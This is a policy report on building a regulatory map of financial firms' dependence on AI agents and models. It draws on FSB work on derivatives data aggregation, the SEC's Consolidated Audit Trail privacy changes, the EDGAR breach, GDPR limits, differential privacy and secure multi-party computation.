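| V uses M | From the banks or V, if the agent supports a critical function | From V, by FTC order or perhaps a bank supervisor's examination | From V, if relevant to financial stability |
| Retailers 1 and 2 use M | From the retailers or M's developer, only to check compliance | From either side, by FTC order | No general power |
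| Retailer 6 uses N | From the retailer or N's developer, only to check compliance | From either side, by FTC order | No general power |

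## Can countries combine their data?

Even if the EU, the US and the UK used every power in that table, they would have three separate records. A German bank may use an agent from a French vendor that runs on an American model, and no single country's reports would necessarily show the whole chain. Derivatives regulators have faced this problem for more than a decade, because banks trade swaps across borders but report them under national rules. By September 2014, 11 jurisdictions had 25 trade repositories running or announced, according to the FSB (2014).

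### Three ways to join the repositories

The FSB's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014), a draft published that February, compared three options:

- A central database would regularly copy trades from every repository, remove duplicates and show each authority the records it had a right to see.
- A central index would leave the trades where they were. It would record which repository held what, then fetch and combine the trades needed to answer a request.
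- Each authority could collect records from the repositories itself, under the rules of each country. Authorities were already doing this.

The draft gives an example that resembles an indirect dependency. In it, a central bank wants to know how heavily the market relies on Bank A for insurance against a country's default. Some firms bought the insurance from A, while others bought it from firms that had bought it from A. To trace these links, the central bank needs data on trades between foreign firms whose names it may have no right to see.

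A central body could solve this by replacing each firm's name with a code and using the same code in every repository's data. The central bank could then follow the links without learning who the firms were. If each repository chose its own codes, one firm would look like several.

The final study called the database and the index "highly preferable". An authority that collected the data itself could use it to help catch market abuse, but would meet only part of its other needs. This approach also takes more negotiation. If each pair of the 11 jurisdictions needed an agreement, they would have to sign 55 (11 × 10 / 2), while a central body would need only 11.

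Some in the industry objected. According to The OTC Space's *Feedback to The FSB on Their Data Aggregation Consultation*, the Futures and Options Association called the work premature until the FSB had defined what global data was for. The criticism was only partly fair, since the draft listed uses for the data and worked through several examples. But the draft had no cost estimate, and the final study called for more work on law, governance, technology and cost before anyone launched a project.

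Neither the database nor the index appears to exist today. *Central banks and trade repositories derivatives data* (Serena Garralda and Tissot, 2018), a survey of 50 central banks, reports that no jurisdiction could obtain a global overview of derivatives trades in October 2018. About 75% of central banks could see individual trades or positions held by repositories in their own jurisdiction, but only 40% could see those held by foreign repositories. Only 18% could share non-public derivatives data with foreign authorities.

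More recent work on other financial data suggests that sharing is still difficult. An FSB (2025) task force studying non-bank firms, such as hedge funds, is exploring "whether and how" authorities could share information about serious threats. Non-bank firms hold 51% of the world's financial assets, according to XBRL International's *FSB annual report flags data gaps as nonbank finance risk rises* (2026). Yet Bloomberg reported in *Watchdog FSB Waters Down Proposals on Shadow Bank Leverage* that the FSB had weakened its own proposals for cross-border sharing of data on these firms' borrowing.

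### Laws that kept the data apart

The FSB's *Thematic Review on OTC Derivatives Trade Reporting* (2015) found that some laws stopped firms from reporting full information to a repository, and others stopped foreign authorities from accessing the data it held.

At the first stage, the usual obstacle was a secrecy or privacy law protecting the other party to the trade. Many countries let a firm name its client in a foreign repository only if the client agreed, sometimes separately for each trade. Mexico barred its firms from reporting trades made in Mexico directly to a foreign repository it had not recognised.

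Some regulators responded by allowing masking, where a firm reports the trade but hides the other party's name. The practice was supposed to be temporary. But some regulators relied mainly on firms' claims that foreign secrecy laws prevented reporting, and did not always check whether this was true.

At the second stage, ten jurisdictions had no legal way to give foreign authorities direct access and no specific plan to create one. The US and the EU allowed it, but each set conditions that the other could not easily meet. The US required a foreign regulator to promise to cover certain legal costs of the repository and its American supervisor. The EU required an international agreement with any country that had its own repositories, and some US authorities said this would count as a treaty, which they might not have the power to make. No foreign authority had direct access to the data reported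 under US rules.

FSB members agreed to remove the barriers to full reporting by June 2018 and to end masking by the end of that year. The FSB's *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018) found that all but three of the 25 member jurisdictions had dealt with the barriers. Mexico still had one that a client's consent could not overcome. Saudi Arabia required its own authority's approval before a firm reported to a foreign repository. China said it had no barriers, but some firms disagreed.

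This result is weaker than it sounds, because a country passed the test if clients could give one lasting consent, even if some refused. Firms said that governments and sovereign wealth funds, which can be very large investors, often would not consent. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, argued that requiring consent was itself a barrier.

Five jurisdictions still allowed masking in 2018: Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Singapore and the US (for swaps overseen by the CFTC). Masked trades were typically 5% or less of the total, though the share reached 11% for equity derivatives at one repository. EU authorities reported a rate of zero, explaining that the EU did not allow masking. But some firms told the FSB that they had masked some of the trades they reported under EU rules, so the zero may reflect the ban rather than the data.

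Legal changes also made access easier for foreign authorities. The US Congress repealed the requirement that they promise to cover legal costs in December 2015, and the CFTC removed it from its own rules in June 2018. The European Commission proposed dropping the need for an international agreement. But only a minority of the repositories that allowed foreign access said they had provided it directly, and some said that no foreign authority had applied.

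### Ten years to agree on the fields

Authorities also needed to describe trades in the same way. Suppose two banks agree a swap and then send it to a clearing house. In 2014, some jurisdictions recorded this as a change to the original swap, while others recorded that the original had ended and new swaps had replaced it. Both descriptions were accurate, but adding up the records would give the wrong number of swaps.

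The FSB (2014) recommended faster work on common codes for firms, trades and products, and on common definitions for the most important data fields. It gave much of this work to two international committees, one of central banks and one of securities regulators. The committees published drafts for comment and issued guidance, which each country then had to write into its own rules.

The code for firms, the LEI, already existed. The committees published their first drafts on trade codes and common fields in 2015 and completed the main guidance in 2017 and 2018. The EU's corresponding rules took effect in April 2024. Reaching agreement took about four years from the FSB's request, and putting it into EU law took another six. A common format for AI agents could therefore be slow to help even if countries agreed on it quickly.

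### One call, two dependencies

Suppose a German insurer's agent calls model M at 12:30 a.m. on 5 June. The insurer reports the call to a German authority, and M's developer reports it to an American one.

| Field | German report | US report |
|---|---|---|
| Calling side | The insurer | The insurer's IT subsidiary, which holds the account |
| Called side | The developer's Irish subsidiary, which signed the contract | The developer's US parent company |
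| Local date | 5 June | 4 June |

Every entry is correct, but a computer that compared names and dates would record two dependencies. If both reports included the random code that the agent sent with its request, the computer could match them to one call. Hourly counts would not contain a code for each call, so the two sides could use a code for the insurer's account instead.

The error would inflate the share of foreign suppliers. Suppose Germany has 100 agents, of which 60 use M and 40 use a German model, N. Both N's developer and its customers report to the German authority, which can remove the duplicates. If someone added the American records without matching them to the German ones, M would appear to have 120 dependencies and N 40. M's apparent share would rise from 60% to 75% only because its developer is abroad.

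Nobody can correct for double counting using national totals alone. If Germany reports 1,000 dependencies and the US reports 1,500, the true number could be anywhere from 1,500, if the German ones are all in the American data, to 2,500, if none are. The Financial Stability Board reached the same conclusion about swaps. It also warned that removing every name makes duplicates impossible to find, partly because each trade's code contains a company identifier and must be removed too.

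Countries could avoid the problem by counting each dependency only where the deployer is based. The US would then leave the German insurer out of its total. This method would need no shared code, but it would miss deployers in any country that did not collect reports.

### Would records of AI agents fit together?

The G7's minimum elements for an AI bill of materials could serve as a common format, but firms would have to fill in the plain-text entries consistently for computers to match them. Countries would also need to agree on what counts as one agent. Under the design discussed in Estonia, a person would have one code for all their agents. If that person used five products, a country that registered each product separately would count five agents while Estonia counted one, and both counts would be correct, as with the cleared swap. Counting organisations and the products they use would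 avoid some of this problem, because countries already agree on how to identify a company.

Laws that keep data inside a country would rule out some designs. In 2014, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) found that trade repositories in Brazil, India, Russia and Turkey could send data only to national authorities, which would have prevented them from supplying a foreign central database directly. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Keeping records in each country and sending only the answers to queries abroad may be easier, though the FSB warned that even a central index would require several countries to change their laws.

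Governments will also withhold some records for national security. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for defence or national security, so authorities could not use it to collect data on them. If a defence ministry depended on M, its country could report the ministry as an unnamed user with a code that stayed the same in every report, as the CFTC required for some swaps in which a party's identity was masked. Other countries could then count the dependency without knowing whose it was. Some governments would refuse to reveal even that, so the combined map should show which sectors each country had left out.

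China, where the Qwen and DeepSeek open-weight models are developed, is not in the G7. If a German company used a service hosted in China, the German authority would have no second report to check the German one against. China's absence would matter less if the company downloaded Qwen, because the developer could not report the calls anyway and the authority could identify the model from its hash. The authority would have more trouble learning about flaws the developer had found, or which earlier model a version came from.

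### Sharing records, totals or answers

Countries could exchange their full records, exchange only totals, or each run the same query on their own records and share the answers.

| Method | What crosses the border | Can it trace a chain? | Can it remove duplicates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full records | Names, suppliers and dates | Yes | Yes, with shared identifiers |
| Totals | Counts for each country or supplier | No | No |
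| Common query | Answers to an agreed question | Yes, one link at a time | Only if the answers include matching codes |

Suppose banks 3, 4 and 5 are in Germany, vendor V is in France and M's developer is in the US. M fails, and the authorities send each country a common query asking which companies use M directly. Germany finds none, because its banks reported only V. France names V. The authorities then ask which companies use V's agent, and Germany names the three banks.

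Two rounds of questions are enough to trace the chain, and the banks' names never leave Germany. One round would have missed all three banks, and a longer chain would need more than two, so the authorities need to keep asking until no new suppliers appear.

The answers can still count a company twice. If bank 3 has a Paris branch that reports in France, France would count it as another user of V. Each country could turn LEIs into codes with the same hash function, so bank 3 would have the same code in both answers. But LEIs are public, and a computer could hash all 3.4 million of them in seconds and match each code to its bank. To prevent this, the countries would have to add a secret value to each LEI before hashing it, and any authority that knew the secret could still identify the banks. Methods for computing on encrypted data could reduce that risk.

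A common query seems the best starting point for agents. It avoids copying records that change every day, and a country can refuse a question without leaving the arrangement. It is less useful for explaining a single faulty answer, because the countries involved would need to exchange the relevant traces. The other authorities also could not see mistakes in a country's underlying records, so they might ask it to check a few links against reports from the other side of each link.

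Authorities would have to sign data-sharing agreements before an outage. One trade repository told the FSB that it could connect a foreign regulator within weeks of the authorities signing an agreement, which is quick enough for a study of the swaps market but too slow for responding to a model failure. A few countries could start by tracing one widely used model together, to check whether their identifiers match and fix any mismatches before an outage.

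## What harm could a central map do, and how can it be limited?

Anyone who stole a record that lets authorities find every company relying on model M could use it to find those companies too. The record could also expose business secrets and the private lives of the people that agents serve. The harm depends mostly on what the record contains, so an authority can limit the harm by choosing the fields carefully before collecting any data.

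### A list of shared weak points

An attacker who wants to disrupt many banks at once has to find out what they have in common, and a central map would show this. In the six-agent example, it would show that an attack on M could affect five agents and an attack on vendor V could affect three. V may also be a small company with weaker defences than the banks that buy from it. Version records would be even more sensitive, because an attacker could choose targets from the list a regulator keeps to warn owners whose agents still run a faulty version.

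Attackers can already learn some of this from internet scans and public supplier lists, as researchers have. But outsiders struggle to find out which firms buy from which vendors, and a central map would show them.

Regulators do lose sensitive data. In 2016, a hacker got into the test-filing section of EDGAR, the SEC's online system for US companies' official reports. Some companies had put real, unpublished earnings in their test filings, although the tests only checked whether the system would accept the file. The SEC (2019) alleged that traders used the stolen files to trade before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million. Prosecutors counted thousands of stolen filings (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme*).

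The SEC detected the breach in 2016 and fixed the flaw promptly, but it learned only in August 2017 that someone may have traded on the files, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief Clayton Reveals Cyber Breach in EDGAR* (2017). Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, at first said the hackers had reached no personal information. He later disclosed that they had obtained two people's names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Private information of two people compromised in SEC hack*. An authority whose dependency map was stolen might be just as slow to work out what the thieves had taken. The map would also stay useful to them for longer than an unpublished earnings report, which loses its value once the company publishes it, because firms can take months to change suppliers.

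The rules for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) are meant to prevent theft and misuse of its data. Users must pass more than one login check and can see only what their role allows. The operator encrypts the data and logs what users do, and everyone with access must agree to use the data only for regulation. The rules provide less control over data that a user has downloaded, because each exchange then applies its own security policies, which must be "comparable" to those of the central system. In April 2026, the SEC asked whether those policies should be uniform instead.

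### What suppliers and call counts give away

Suppose V makes 2 million calls a month to M, and each costs half a cent at M's public price. A rival with access to the map could estimate V's monthly bill at $10,000, compare it with V's prices and work out how far to undercut them. A sudden rise in calls would suggest that V had won a large customer. M's developer could learn that firms 3, 4 and 5 buy from V, then offer them its own agent.

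A company that helped run a central database could get access to its rivals' data without stealing it. The exchanges that run the CAT also compete for brokers' orders. Data Boiler, a technology company, asked the SEC whether the CAT's customer codes and logs could help exchanges attract those orders. It suspected this but offered no evidence, and the rules forbid exchanges from using other firms' data commercially. An authority could avoid similar suspicion by barring model providers and agent vendors from running a central record of agents.

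Software suppliers have raised similar objections to sharing a software bill of materials (SBOM), with some fearing that a component list would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which led the government's early work on SBOMs, replied in 2021 that attackers do not need an SBOM to find a flaw, that the list contains no source code, and that a supplier need not publish it. These answers are good for a single product but weaker for a central map, because an attacker could compare thousands of products to find the component they share, and because call counts, unlike a component list, reveal sales.

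### What agent records can hold

Full records of what agents do are far more personal than a list of suppliers. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that prompts and answers often contain personal details and confidential business information. Their example is an assistant that sends its user's address to a delivery company. The traveller described earlier would have mentioned both a medical condition and a secret job interview in one prompt asking for a flight. A pharmacy's refund agent could record a customer's name, the medicine they bought and why they returned it.

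Interaction records still reveal information after their text is deleted. A record of a call to a fertility clinic's booking agent reveals something about the caller's health even without the prompt. Services that share a trace identifier can use it to track a person, just as they could with a shared agent identifier. Even a log that holds only hashes shows that an interaction took place and when.

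Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it, or using a different identifier for each service where nobody needs to link them. Using different identifiers would make it harder to trace an error across companies.

### How the CAT lost its customers' names

The CAT shows how hard it can be to decide how much personal data a regulator needs. The SEC first wanted customers' identities in the system so that investigators could quickly find out who was behind a suspicious trade. Over the next ten years, it stopped requiring almost all of that identifying data.

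| Date | What brokers had to report about a US customer |
|---|---|
| 2016 plan | Name, address, date of birth, Social Security or taxpayer number, and account number |
| March 2020 | Name, address and year of birth, with a code made from the Social Security number |
| February 2025 | The code; name, address and year of birth became optional |
| January 2026 | The code; the other three fields disappear |

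In 2020, the SEC let brokers stop reporting the most sensitive details, reasoning that the remaining details were little more than a phone book would show. The SEC (2025) later decided that collecting even names and addresses was no longer worth the risk, because criminals had become more sophisticated and regulators could get the details from brokers. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) extended this decision to foreign customers and companies, and allowed the operator to delete the names it already held. The exchanges expected the change to save $7–9 million a year, after a one-time cost of about $5 million.

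The code lets regulators follow a customer without knowing who the customer is. The broker runs the customer's Social Security number through a hash function and sends the result to a separate part of the CAT, which converts it into the code and attaches the code to the customer's orders. If the customer uses three brokers, their orders all carry the same code. A regulator who needs the name asks one of the brokers.

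The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, pointed out that a thief who stole the hashed values could recover the original numbers by trying every possibility, as with the hashed company codes described earlier. There are only a billion possible Social Security numbers, so trying them all at a million a second would take about 17 minutes. The exchanges replied that they had to keep the hashed values because otherwise a returning customer would get a new code each time, and that they stored them in an isolated database that very few staff could enter. The SEC accepted this. Adding a secret value would be a poor remedy, because every broker would need to know it and thousands of companies are unlikely to keep a secret. Markets Media's *SEC Cuts Cost of Consolidated Audit Trail* reports that the SEC approved a revised way of generating the codes in March 2026.

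### Surveillance or slower investigations

Some critics say removing the names does not solve the problem. In *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce objects to the government recording every investor's stock and options orders without any suspicion of wrongdoing. She trusts the current staff, but argues that limits on government power must guard against the few people who might use the data to stalk personal or political enemies. The American Securities Association, a trade group, calls the system "warrantless government surveillance".

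SIFMA's narrower point was that once a regulator has linked the code to a person for one inquiry, the regulator can follow that person's trades indefinitely and across every broker. A regulator can get the name behind a code with one request to a broker, so the New York Stock Exchange overstated the case when it told the SEC that the codes pose no privacy risk because they contain no personal information.

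Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wanted to keep the names. It argued that the SEC needs them to spot illegal trading and find the culprits quickly, and that criminals could steal the same details from banks and brokers anyway. The SEC admitted that investigations would slow down. Regulators can no longer search by name or address, and may drop some inquiries because contacting many brokers takes too much work. A foreign customer who gives different identity documents to different brokers may also get several codes.

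But the SEC's staff said the extra time does not usually seriously delay an investigation. FINRA and the exchanges also supported the change. They use the data, so their support is fairly good evidence that investigators seldom needed a name at once.

The change also moved some of the risk to the older electronic blue sheets, through which regulators now get more names. The Financial Information Forum says a single reply can contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers. An authority that keeps names out of its central record of agents should therefore build a secure way to request them at the same time.

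### What EU law would allow

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. An organisation also may not keep the data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. An authority would therefore have to start with the question it wants to answer and justify each field it collects. To find out which companies were using M when it failed, the authority needs company names and the time, but not customers' prompts.

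The GDPR protects people rather than companies, so most company identifiers fall outside it. A code that stands for a person usually remains personal data for anyone who can reasonably find out whose it is. The CAT's customer code would probably count as personal data, since a regulator can ask a broker for the customer's name.

Records that leave out content can still violate EU law. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made phone and internet companies keep records of who had contacted whom, when and from where. The records held no conversations, but they covered practically everyone, and the law put too few limits on access. A central database of every call made by people's personal AI assistants would be open to the same challenge. Hourly counts of calls between companies would be much easier to defend.

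### A record without content

A minimal record could have five fields. For one hour on 4 June, firm 3 and V might report:

| Calling organisation | Called organisation | Version | Hour | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 3 | V | V's agent, May release | 9–10 a.m. | 240 |
| V | M's developer | M-7 | 9–10 a.m. | 3,100 |

The record has no prompts, customer names, account numbers or trace identifiers. In practice, the first two columns would hold legal entity identifiers (LEIs), which many firms would first have to get. Fewer than 38,000 of the 4.2 million US companies and other legal entities in the CAT's customer records, or under 1%, had an LEI.

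The form should also reject any entry not on a list of valid codes. The exchanges dropped employers' tax numbers from the CAT partly because these have nine digits, like Social Security numbers, so a broker could type a person's number into the wrong field. A version field that accepted free text could similarly end up holding a person's name, as in "Anna's assistant".

The record would work well for tracing whom a supplier's failure could affect, since the two rows lead back from M to V and firm 3. But the authority would see only organisations, not individual agents, so it would have to ask firm 3 which of its services used V. The sixth field suggested earlier, for failed calls, would show when the trouble started and reveal little more about anyone.

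The record is less precise about which firms were exposed to a flawed version. If M-7 had the flaw, the two rows would show that firm 3 was using V's agent while V was using M-7. But V might have sent firm 3's requests to another model during that hour, so the authority would get a list of firms that may have been exposed, and V would have to say which ones were.

The record is an hourly count, so an investigator could not use it to trace an error from one company to the next. They could use it only to decide which companies to ask for their full traces.

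### How a count of one can expose a person

Suppose a six-person accounting firm shares one assistant, and the assistant's record shows a single call to a fertility clinic's booking agent between 9 and 10 p.m. Only one employee was working that late. Any colleague who saw the entry would know who made the call, even though the entry contains no name or prompt.

If the authority hides small counts but publishes totals, readers may still be able to work out the hidden counts. Suppose it hides every count below ten, but reports that the clinic's agent received 53 calls that hour and that four other firms made 12, 11, 14 and 15 of them. Those four add up to 52, so the accounting firm must have made the remaining call. To prevent this, the authority would also have to hide a second firm's count or round the total.

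### Safeguards and what they cost

The authority could give each user only the detail their work requires. Staff dealing with an outage would see current supplier links, investigators would record a reason before opening hourly counts, and outside researchers would get only totals. This limits what a thief can reach with one stolen password. It may also slow the response to an outage if someone needs data they don't have permission to see. Restricting access does little about Peirce's worry, since a person with legitimate access can invent a reason. The SEC has asked whether AI could spot misuse in the CAT's logs and whether to publish how many people use the data and for what. Publishing this information would take little work and would help outsiders question how the data is used.

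Deleting data early limits what anyone can steal. An authority that kept hourly counts for three months instead of three years would hold about a twelfth as many. But some flaws go unnoticed for years, as the one in Log4j did for eight, so old records may still be needed. The authority could delete the counts but keep the dates of first and last use, which reveal much less about a firm's business.

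The authority could also make counts less exact by storing ranges, such as "100 to 999 calls", or by adding random noise to each figure. Differential privacy, a common method, draws the noise from a distribution with a chosen scale. With a scale of 10, the noise is larger than 30 calls only about 5% of the time, so it hardly matters for V's 3,100 calls to M. Any published figure is at most e^(1/10), or about 1.11, times as likely with the accounting firm's single call as without it, so a reader learns almost nothing about whether that call happened. If the employee had made 20 calls in that hour, the ratio could reach e², or 7.4, and the protection would be much weaker. The authority would also have to publish the same noisy figure each time, because someone who could ask 100 times and average the answers would remove most of the noise.

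A more serious problem is that noise can hide vital dependencies in the map itself. The agent described earlier that checks its permissions once each morning also produces a count of one, so noise would hide that dependency as thoroughly as the call to the clinic. The authority should therefore add noise to the figures it publishes, but not to the copy its outage staff use.

Firms could instead keep their own records and answer questions when asked, so no single break-in would expose everything. Peirce asks whether a system without a central database would protect people better. It would probably protect them better from mass surveillance, but thousands of firms would have to secure sensitive records, and some would do it badly. A request also alerts the firm that someone is investigating. The SEC acknowledged that losing foreign customers' details could delay "swift and covert" action. Secrecy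 matters less in an outage, when everyone involved already knows something is wrong, so this approach suits full traces of agents better than it suits fraud cases.

### Adding figures that nobody reveals

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing anyone their own figures. Suppose a regulator wants to know how many customers an hour firms 3, 4 and 5 together serve through V's agent. The numbers are 120, 45 and 300, and each firm wants to keep its own number secret.

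Each firm splits its number into three shares. It picks the first two at random between 0 and 999, then chooses the third so that the last three digits of the sum equal its number. Firm 3's number is 120. It picks 417 and 862, so its third share is 841, which brings the sum to 2,120. Each firm keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two.

| Whose number | Share held by firm 3 | Share held by firm 4 | Share held by firm 5 |
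|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 3 (120) | 417 | 862 | 841 |
| Firm 4 (45) | 233 | 590 | 222 |
| Firm 5 (300) | 908 | 76 | 316 |
| Sum, last three digits | 558 | 528 | 379 |

Each firm adds the shares it holds and gives the regulator only the last three digits. The regulator adds 558, 528 and 379 to get 1,465 and again keeps the last three digits, 465, which is the true total (120 + 45 + 300). This works as long as the total is below 1,000, and firms with larger numbers would use more digits. Firm 4 has seen only 862 from firm 3, a random number that would be just as likely whether firm 3 served 5 customers or 500.

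Abbe, Khandani and Lo proposed using such methods for financial exposures in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2012). Banks could calculate combined risks, including concentration indexes, without giving their positions to each other or to a trusted third party. The index described at the start needs only two secure sums, one of the firms' numbers and one of their squares. For the three firms, the index is 106,425 / 465², or 0.49. In 2015, Estonian researchers applied the method to real government data, using software from Cybernetica to link millions of tax records with students' education records without exposing either set.

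The method protects the inputs but does not check them, so a firm that entered 12 instead of 120 would make the total wrong without anyone noticing. With only three firms, any two could pool their numbers and subtract them from the total to learn the third firm's number. Firms 3, 4 and 5 could not use the method to measure their reliance on M unless V also took part, because they do not know that V uses M.

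Secure sums would suit a yearly measure of concentration, especially across borders, where secrecy laws make countries reluctant to share their records. They would not help during an outage, when the authority needs names rather than totals.
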